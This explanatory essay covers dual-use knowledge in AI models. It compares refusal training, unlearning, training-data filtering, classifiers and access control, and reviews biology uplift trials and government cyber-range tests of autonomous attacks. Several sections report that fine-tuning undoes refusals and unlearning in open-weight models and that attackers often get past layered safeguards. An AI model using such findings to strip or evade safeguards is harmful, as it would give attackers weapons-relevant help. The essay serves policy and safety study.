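# Dual-Use Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models: Removing Refusal and Removing Capability

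## General-purpose models, refusals and dual use

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. The best-known kind is the large language model, which reads and writes text. The same model can translate a letter, explain a proof and find a bug in a program. Much of the knowledge in such a model is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Knowledge of virology, for example, helps people design vaccines but could also help someone misuse a pathogen. Developers can leave the knowledge in the model and stop it from answering certain requests, or they can try to produce a model without that knowledge.

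To a user, a model that refuses a task looks much the same as one that lacks the capability. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. If a security analyst gives the model a compiled program (the file a computer runs, without the source code that programmers wrote) and asks it to find vulnerabilities, it does not answer. It would answer if the analyst supplied the source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company blocks the search in compiled files because defenders tend to work from source code, while attackers often have only the compiled file. The company knows that some people have innocent reasons for such searches.

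Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in a second form, Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted customers. The two have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. With safeguards off, the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a test that used known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Fable 5.1 therefore has this ability too, but separate programs called classifiers, rather than the model itself, decline requests to use it. They screen the conversation and, on most interfaces, pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore counts Fable 5.1 as no more useful for cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, although it has the same weights as the strongest cyber model the company has released.

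A low test score from a model that refuses questions is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own documentation, it has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. OpenAI changed only the limit on what it answers and who may use it. On a test of knowledge about biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. With refusals scored as zero, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, to allow for capability that safety training may hide. On that measure GPT-Rosalind-6 scored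 85.0 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability.

### How a model learns, and learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a network over an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Even research models are trained at a large scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and they say these do not compete with other open models of that size. The network acquires skills by learning to predict text, rather than by having developers add them one at a time. To predict the text of virology papers well, it has to learn some virology, just as it learns grammar. A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has no settled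 way of responding, and it may continue a question with another question.

Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, shapes how the model responds. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two common ways of shaping what a model declines to do. Developers can fine-tune on examples in which the right reply to a harmful request is to decline it. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect people's preferences between answers, train a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. Both methods rely on the model generalising from its training examples to new requests. It does so unevenly, refusing some harmless questions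 and answering some harmful ones.

A model is usually trained to refuse after it has acquired the knowledge that refusals are meant to guard, so a developer can have a version without refusal training. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version from the training process, which has no safeguards, and gives outside testers models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both.

### Where the safeguards sit

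A developer can intervene at every point along this path. Before pretraining, it can leave text on a hazardous subject out of the data. After pretraining, it can train refusals or try unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge or skills. It can place filters around the deployed model, like Anthropic's classifiers, which screen what users send and what the model returns. It can also limit who can use the model or its less restricted form.

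Access control can distinguish between users who send the same query, which the other measures do badly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026, it observed that the queries that help security professionals and biologists could be dangerous coming from somebody else. A filter works mostly from the query, and improving how it reads the query will not separate two users who send the same words. The developer has to find out who is asking or refuse both. For Fable 5, Anthropic at first redirected most biology and chemistry requests to its weaker model and planned a trusted access programme for researchers.

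Developers usually combine these measures. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth and notes that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Combining safeguards also makes it easy to credit the wrong one. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined one version of an OpenAI model under several safeguard settings. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only those would have had no sign that the model itself rarely refused.

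All this depends on the developer keeping the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them and gives customers access through an online service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, inspect them, alter them and run them on their own machines. The download does not include the provider's filters or access control. Microsoft and NVIDIA say in joint guidance, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

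Refusal training and unlearning change a model's weights, so their effects are still present when the weights are released. But anyone who has the weights can train them further. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing techniques for making models resist such tampering. Leaving a subject out of the pretraining data holds up better, because the new owner has to teach the model the subject rather than remove a refusal or recover hidden knowledge. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models. The problem is somewhat urgent because the International AI Safety Report puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

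### Suppression, removal and prevention

A capability is something a model can reliably do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so when asked. Three terms describe what a safeguard does to a capability.

*Suppression* stops a capability from showing while what underlies it stays in the model.

*Removal* takes what underlies the capability out of a trained model.

*Prevention* is training a model so that the capability never forms, or forms only in a part that the developer can delete.

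The last clause of the definition of prevention covers designs like the one in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, where researchers confined what a model learned from virology texts to a separate group of neurons. The model has the virology capability unless those neurons are deleted.

A filter around the model is clearly suppression, and Siddiqui and colleagues class ordinary refusal training as suppression too. Unlearning is harder to classify. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target its outputs. This distinction is useful, but it sorts methods by their aim, and a method can change many parameters and still leave knowledge that a little further training can recover. *SoK* (2025), a survey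 of unlearning, uses the more careful labels "removal-intended" and "suppression-intended", and treats full, irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee. It seems best to use "unlearning" for the procedure and "removal" for a result that the procedure may or may not achieve.

The most useful measure is the *recovery cost*, which is the data, computation and skill needed to bring back a blocked or removed capability. It allows very different safeguards to be compared, provided one also specifies who is trying to recover the capability. Anthropic can recover what Fable 5.1 withholds by changing a setting. An outsider with only an online account has to defeat the classifiers, while someone who held the weights would not face them at all.

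The natural comparison for an unlearned model is one that never learned the subject. If the unlearned model regains its old performance after a little fine-tuning, and the other model needs far more to reach it, then the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge. Anthropic and its collaborators found roughly this pattern in the experiments behind the virology design. A small amount of fine-tuning restored what unlearning had suppressed, whereas a model with the group of neurons deleted resisted retraining about as well as one whose data had never included the subject. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

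O'Brien and colleagues do not think this is much in absolute terms, since anybody equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands for little more money. They suspect that the expensive part is good data, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, though they concede that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such data relates to its effect. Any measurement of the effort needed for recovery is also only an upper bound, because testers may have missed an easier method.

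Some critics conclude from such findings that removal is futile, because knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to cut out. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that making a capability harder to recover is still worthwhile, since most realistic attackers have limited resources. That seems right, but it means that a claim to have "removed" a capability is incomplete unless it specifies how hard the capability is to recover, and for whom.

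### What WMDP measures

Researchers studying removal need to test whether a model still has hazardous knowledge without publishing that knowledge in the test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) for this purpose. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average. The original paper counts 4,157 questions, while the set described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The evaluator checks which of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, so a written refusal does not affect the score.

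Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about proxies for the dangerous knowledge: a precursor to it, a neighbouring topic in the same field, or one of the several components an attack would need. Experts then flagged anything sensitive, and the team dropped it. One biology question asks, in effect, which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist needs to know.

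Li and colleagues tested whether ignorance of the proxy implies ignorance of the sensitive knowledge it stands in for. They privately gave two models 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning. Each time, the models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence for biology, but it leaves open the other two fields and concerns only knowledge that fits in a multiple-choice question.

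Li and colleagues treat a low score as more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A trial that ends in a working exploit comes much closer to testing the ability to cause harm than WMDP, which tests only knowledge of facts related to a hazard.

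Later work has found weaknesses even in the narrower measurement. O'Brien and colleagues got 46 per cent on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so a middling score may reflect test-taking habits rather than any knowledge of biology. They then used stricter subsets, one of which leaves out every question that three other models could guess from the options alone. *SHRED* (2026) examined the biology and cybersecurity texts supplied with the benchmark as material for models to forget, and found that many of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. For cybersecurity, fewer than half of the correct answers shared even one longer keyword with the texts, and many of those matches were coincidences. A model could therefore forget the texts thoroughly and still answer many of the questions correctly.

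The viral-vector question also shows that removing a harmful capability can remove useful knowledge. When Li and colleagues tried an unlearning method on WMDP, the model kept most of its general biology and computer science knowledge but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security knowledge. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method will separate them cleanly. It remains unclear whether removing a model's refusals really differs from removing its capability, or whether the two differ only in how much effort it takes to reverse them. It is also unclear what a developer should do when the harmful ability and the useful one overlap.

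## Why a general capability can serve a harmful end

A model can be useful for a harmful purpose even if its developer never trained it for one. Some of its knowledge is equally useful for good and bad ends, and some of its skills carry over to tasks that nobody had in mind. It may also combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful, or work with information that a user supplies. These four mechanisms often operate together, but distinguishing them is useful because a safeguard that addresses one may not affect the others.

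Benign and harmful work can draw on the same knowledge. Vaccine design and the misuse of a pathogen, for example, both draw on virology. Siddiqui and colleagues infer that developers will find it hard to draw an absolute line around harmful knowledge without losing what benign work requires. The overlap seems to shrink as the content becomes more specific. Doctors, students and vaccine developers all need basic virology, but hardly any need detailed operational guidance on making a pathogen more lethal. Siddiqui and colleagues would prohibit such guidance in every context.

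Knowledge of security vulnerabilities that could help an attacker can also help a model write secure code. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones elsewhere. It could then write insecure code for the people its developer wanted to protect.

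Skills are less tied to a subject than facts are. A model that has learned to break a long job into steps, notice when a step has failed and try another way can use those skills to move a company's database or to break into it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, increasingly regards skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

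AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* offers some support for this view by comparing two trends. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Figures from METR, a non-profit research organisation, imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The rates would be similar if the same improvements drove both abilities, but also if developers were training hard on both, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

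Harmless pieces of knowledge can be harmful when combined. Barez and colleagues worry that a model stripped of its knowledge of security exploits could rebuild it from basic programming concepts. In chemistry, a model might similarly work out something dangerous that none of its training texts contained. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* says that removing all knowledge of high-school chemistry to prevent this would probably be overbroad.

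Barez and colleagues argue for this possibility but do not measure it. It is surely more serious for knowledge that a model can derive from what it still knows. A model has a much harder time reconstructing facts that people discovered only by experiment, such as which of a hundred similar compounds worked. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend safeguards around the deployed system against harmful answers that a model derives. A filter on the output can catch a dangerous answer whether the model remembered it or derived it.

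A model can also use information that it never learned in training. Through in-context learning, it can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt (the text that a user or another program supplies) without any change to its weights. A user can paste in a scientific paper, and a model with a search tool can fetch one. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use such information when it was in the prompt. Leaving a subject out of the training data therefore protects best when the documents are hard to obtain or the user would not know which ones to look for.

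### Finding a flaw in software

Suppose a company runs a program that lets customers upload files. An engineer at the company and a criminal outside it both want to know whether an unusual file could make the program do something it should not.

The engineer and the criminal begin with the same work and learn the same things about the program from it. Each has to work out what the program is meant to do and what its programmers assumed about the files. Each then looks for a place where the code relies on one of those assumptions without checking it, and tries an input that breaks the assumption. Much suspicious-looking code turns out to be harmless, so both must rule out false alarms. Both also want to know how serious the flaw is, because a flaw that only crashes the program is less serious than one that exposes other customers' files.

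From this point, the engineer's work differs from the criminal's. The engineer changes the code, checks that the change breaks nothing else and installs it on every machine. The criminal has to make the flaw work reliably against a copy of the program that somebody else controls, reach a machine that runs it, get past the network's other protections and gain something from the access. The criminal has to do all of this before the company installs the fix.

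Defensive and offensive work can't be fully separated, because defenders also attack their own systems to find out which flaws matter. AISI did this with several frontier models, on a test copy of its own systems with the same defences as the real ones. Every model found something worth patching. The work involved combining techniques into multi-step attacks, which takes skills much like those AISI tests when it assesses how dangerous a model is. A developer who let a model find flaws but blocked it from exploiting them would therefore still help attackers find flaws, which both sides need to do, and would deny defenders a way to check which flaws are urgent.

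### Facts, skills and entanglement

How easily a developer could remove the harmful part of a model and leave the rest depends on what that part is. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is localised information such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. They think the influence of a few identifiable training texts is relatively easy to remove. General knowledge that many texts share is harder to remove, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. The hardest to remove are abilities like sophisticated problem-solving, which draw on both language and reasoning and which nobody can trace to particular texts.

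How much a developer loses by removing knowledge or a skill from a model depends on what else relies on it. A developer could probably remove a model's knowledge of one flaw in an old version of a program, and hardly any user would notice. Removing its ability to work out how an input might make a program behave in ways the programmer did not expect would do more damage, because that ability is also a large part of ordinary debugging. Siddiqui and colleagues note that controlling a capability through the training data requires finding almost every text that gives rise to it. This may be feasible for a single fact, but to remove a skill that ordinary programming texts teach, the developer might have to throw away most of the code in the training data.

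The line between facts and skills is rather blurred. A model that did not know the syntax of a programming language could not write in that language, however well it reasoned. So a developer might disable a narrow skill by removing a few facts it depends on, as long as the model cannot work them out again or look them up.

*Entanglement* is the extent to which a model cannot lose one capability without losing others. It has to be measured and may vary from one subject to another, although some critics of removal treat it as a general property of large models. Barez and colleagues expect capabilities to be spread widely through a model's parameters, which is a reason to expect much entanglement. They also say that researchers do not fully understand how individual parameters relate to the larger patterns that emerge from them.

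The available evidence is easy to over-interpret. Li and colleagues' unlearned model lost introductory virology, perhaps because that knowledge was inseparable from the hazardous material, or perhaps because the method was crude and a better one would have spared it. The damage from one successful removal is therefore only an upper limit on the damage that removal has to cause. Tests can also underestimate the damage, because a model can keep its scores on standard benchmarks and lose something that nobody tested.

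The way a developer trains the model may also affect entanglement. Anthropic's design for confining virology to its own group of neurons was, in effect, an attempt to reduce entanglement in advance. A reasonable guess is that narrow virology facts can be removed fairly easily and general coding skill hardly at all, with introductory virology and computer security somewhere in between. To test this guess, researchers would need to measure the losses subject by subject, using more than one method.

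### From capability to harm

Harm from misuse depends on more than a model's capability. An actor must want to cause the harm and have access to the model in a form that helps, which may mean defeating a developer's safeguards or downloading a model that has none. Someone must also have the practical skill and materials to carry out the attack. The attack must then succeed against existing defences, such as vaccines against a biological attack or security teams against a cyberattack.

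How much a model helps someone depends on what they lack. A trained virologist without a laboratory gains little from a clear explanation of virology, while a well-equipped group that lacks one piece of expertise might gain a lot. Researchers call this gain *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other means available. A correct answer that the person would have found in a textbook therefore provides little uplift, however alarming it looks.

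### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models help novices with practical biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind that gene therapists use to carry genes.

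Both groups received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models but otherwise worked without guidance. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters cannot explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2 per cent) succeeded in the group with language models, against five (6.6 per cent) in the group without them. So few successes give almost no information about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without models and 40 per cent with them. They estimate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

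Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

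Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under their statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial rather than registering it in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

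Models that beat experts on written biology tests helped novices so little partly because the models made mistakes. In the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People using models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Beginners may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching somebody handle cells may teach the technique better than reading a description of it.

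The trial cannot show what later models would do. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Better models could eliminate errors such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer systems for biology that already make fewer of them. Help with hand skills may improve more slowly, though better use of images or video could change that.

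The trial also does not cover the whole chain from capability to harm. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A novice acting alone would have a harder time. A person with some training, or with more practice at getting answers from a model, might gain more than these participants did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

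### Simulated network attacks

The need for practical skill and materials is less of a barrier in cybersecurity, because a model with access to a computer can run the commands itself. Tests of single skills still don't fully show whether a model can carry out an attack. AISI notes that a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines, so it built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

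In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten.

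These were easy targets in some respects. The attacks began with the intruder already inside the network, and nobody was defending it. AISI adds that the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

AISI also ran open-weight models, which any attacker can obtain, on the network. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder reports that on a set of 70 shorter security tasks, the two open-weight models matched closed models from four to five months earlier. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

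In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and that its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had earlier set the best result on The Last Ones, never succeeded.

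The models used general skills to carry out the attack. They formed hypotheses about the network's protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

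AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into. The simulation had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is now unusual.

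AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair judgement of the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance. But the perfect success rate is not a reliable minimum for attacks on real companies, because the configuration error and the missing security team both made the task easier.

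Models may well be more dangerous in cybersecurity than in biology, given how much of biology requires hands-on laboratory work, but these results and the laboratory trial do not establish the size of the difference. Hong and colleagues studied beginners using models from the middle of 2025, while AISI studied models working alone more than a year later. AISI also did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker, which would have been the closest comparison to the laboratory trial.

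AISI's simulations test the defences less than any other part of the chain. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the design of Zero Energy, does not think the results prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that they also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which would leave an attacker who finds the same flaw much less time to use it.

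## How dual use is analysed for general-purpose technologies

Governments regulated dual-use technologies long before language models existed. The term "dual use" has two main senses. In arms control, a dual-use technology is one intended for civilians that also has military uses. In bioethics, and in most writing about AI, it is one that people can use for benefit or harm. Both senses appear in one chapter of the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004).

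"Dual use" can mean having both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones, and these two senses don't always cover the same cases. An army that uses a language model to patch its own computers has put a civilian technology to military use, though few people would call that harmful. A criminal who uses the same model to write fraudulent emails has no military purpose but does plenty of harm. The second sense therefore fits language models better, but it is very broad, because almost any object can be used to cause harm.

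### Where to draw the line

Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, finds the term in a 1993 US government report on weapons of mass destruction. Early policies mostly tried to stop technologies and materials from spreading. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, credits the National Research Council with moving attention to research itself. The council thought biology could not be controlled the way governments control nuclear weapons material, because the knowledge and equipment had already spread worldwide. It also thought nobody could say in advance, in general terms, which research was legitimate and which should be banned. Many methods for weakening a virus to make a live vaccine, for example, also have offensive uses.

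In 2007 the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid described dual use as a dilemma for the researcher, because the same research can sometimes serve good or bad purposes. Even if the researcher means well, someone else might steal a dangerous agent or exploit the published work. Going ahead may therefore contribute to harm, while stopping gives up the benefit.

In *What is “Dual Use” Research?*, Resnik (2008) objected that Miller and Selgelid never clearly defined the term. He argued that a definition covering only certain microbes and chemicals would be too narrow. It would miss, for example, a 2005 paper that mathematically modelled an attack on the US milk supply. Health officials asked the journal not to publish that paper, but the editors published it because they thought it would help public health agencies prevent or limit such an attack. Resnik also argued that too wide a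 definition would burden harmless research with paperwork.

One way to narrow the definition is to add a threshold. A US biosecurity advisory board limited its concern to research that one could "reasonably" expect others to misapply directly, in a way that threatened public health, agriculture or the environment. Resnik asked whether "reasonably" meant a 5 or a 10 per cent chance, and how many deaths or dollars made a threat. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines the problem as one faced by a person considering a project that will probably create or spread knowledge with both good and bad uses, when the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether going ahead is permissible. This threshold is no more precise, but framing the problem as a decision suits language models better. Hardly anyone doubts that a capable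 model is dual use, but its developer still has to decide whether to train it and in what form to release it.

Forge gives the most detailed definition. An item, which may be knowledge, a technology or an artefact, is dual use if weapons are not its main purpose and it meets one of two conditions. Either there is a high enough risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or there is a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised weapon. Forge takes a threat to mean that some group intends the bad use, so the classification varies with time and place. Australia regulates ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because people can make bombs from it. Under this definition, scissors are dual use between an airport's security screen and the exit from baggage reclaim, but not in a kitchen.

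This deals fairly well with the objection that almost anything can be misused, because for most objects no group both intends the misuse and could carry it out. But Forge's definition covers only weapons, so it excludes most fraud and surveillance, which matter for language models. It also relies on a main purpose, which a general-purpose model hardly has.

Forge's distinction between artefacts and knowledge is also hard to apply to models. He points out that a government that fails to control the supply of an artefact can try again later, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon stays known. The downloaded weights of an open-weight model are an artefact, but they resemble knowledge in this respect because nobody can recall the copies.

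### Naming items or prohibiting purposes

Regulators can control specific items, or they can prohibit a purpose regardless of the item. Export-control lists take the first approach. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists sensors, lasers and avionics among the goods covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that US export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or the performance of computing hardware. A company can therefore measure its product to find out whether a rule applies, without first having to guess a buyer's intentions.

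The biological and chemical weapons conventions define what they prohibit by its purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states may not develop or keep a biological agent or toxin unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies both the kind and the amount. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It applies to agents that nobody had discovered when states signed the treaty, and it lets a vaccine laboratory keep a small stock of a pathogen. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for toxic chemicals, and also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can check.

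A rule about purpose is hard to enforce, because an inspector can see a fermenter but not what its owner plans to do with it. The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the National Research Council, it nevertheless built the largest biological weapons complex ever created, partly under civilian cover, and more than 60,000 people worked in it by the early 1990s.

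Neither approach works well for a technology whose uses nobody can list. A list would have to identify the model itself, perhaps by its size, its score on a test or the amount of computation used to train it. It would then restrict vaccine designers as well as attackers, and it would go out of date as smaller models improved. Export regimes partly address this with "catch-all" rules, which extend controls to an unlisted item when the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for a prohibited weapon.

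The general-purpose criterion needs no updating to cover language models, because a state that used one to develop a biological weapon would already be violating the Biological Weapons Convention. But the criterion gives little guidance to a developer with peaceful purposes who is deciding what to release to millions of strangers.

Developers' safeguards resemble both approaches. Anthropic blocks Claude Fable 5.1 from looking for flaws in compiled programs whatever the user's reason, which works like a very short list. Its vetting of customers for Claude Mythos 5.1 is closer to judging purpose. Refusal training is also meant to distinguish requests by purpose, but often the only evidence is the wording of the request.

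### Why breadth makes restriction costly

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed general-purpose technologies in 1995, using the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Many parts of the economy use such a technology, and it keeps improving. It also makes innovation more productive in the industries that adopt it. For example, a better electric motor leads factory owners to redesign their factories.

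Because of this last property, a restriction may prevent inventions that other people would have built on the technology, as well as blocking current uses. The lost inventions are easy to overlook because nobody complains about a drug that was never invented, although attacks that the restriction prevented are just as hard to count.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that markets tend to invest too little in general-purpose technologies, partly because inventors capture only some of the benefit they create. Similarly, a developer choosing what its model should refuse bears only part of the harm when a refusal stops useful work or an attacker gets an answer. Its commercial interests are therefore a poor guide to how much it should restrict.

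The breadth of a technology does not make every restriction on it expensive, since little innovation depends on the most specific hazardous guidance.

### Electricity, computers and encryption

An electricity company supplies power without asking what its customers will do with it. Governments regulate wiring and appliances and punish crimes, but they do not ration electricity by purpose. Two differences weaken the argument for treating language models the same way. First, a model can provide knowledge. A burglar with an electric drill still has to know how to open the safe, and a model could explain how. Second, the provider of a closed-weight model can read a request and decline it, whereas an electricity company cannot tell from a meter what a customer is doing.

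Computers are a closer comparison, since the same machine can run programs for almost any purpose. Governments have mostly let computers remain general-purpose and controlled exports of the most powerful hardware. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) give the example of the controls on AI chip exports to China that the US introduced in October 2022. They attribute these controls partly to the US government's belief that it could do little to prevent misuse once China had the chips.

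The comparison between AI models and computers fails because someone has to write a program before a computer can do anything harmful, while a model may be able to write the program itself. Chips also have to be made in a factory, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them. And an official can measure a processor's speed much more easily than a model's capabilities, which may depend on how hard testers try to elicit them.

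Encryption is software, so it spreads as easily as a model's weights. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and, to keep it from enemies, allowed companies to export only weakened versions of many products. It lifted most of these limits in 2000, but common software continued to support the weakened encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could still make some browsers and websites use it, which left ordinary users less secure.

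That is a good reason to be wary of deliberately weakened products, but it does not show that restricting a language model must fail too. Strong encryption protects a criminal's messages with the same mathematics that protects a bank's, so no one can weaken it for the criminal alone. A language model has many capabilities, and a developer may be able to remove some and keep most of the rest, as Anthropic's virology design attempts to do. Key length is also a reasonable measure of a cipher's strength, while no single number describes a model as well.

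### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a model is the risk it adds to a world that already has textbooks, search engines and other models. It is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if the developer does not. Unlike uplift, which measures what one person gains, marginal risk covers everyone who might use the model and accounts for the help it gives defenders.

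In the laboratory trial with novices, the control group used only the internet. A similar trial of a new model might instead give the control group an older model, and the difference between the groups would probably be smaller.

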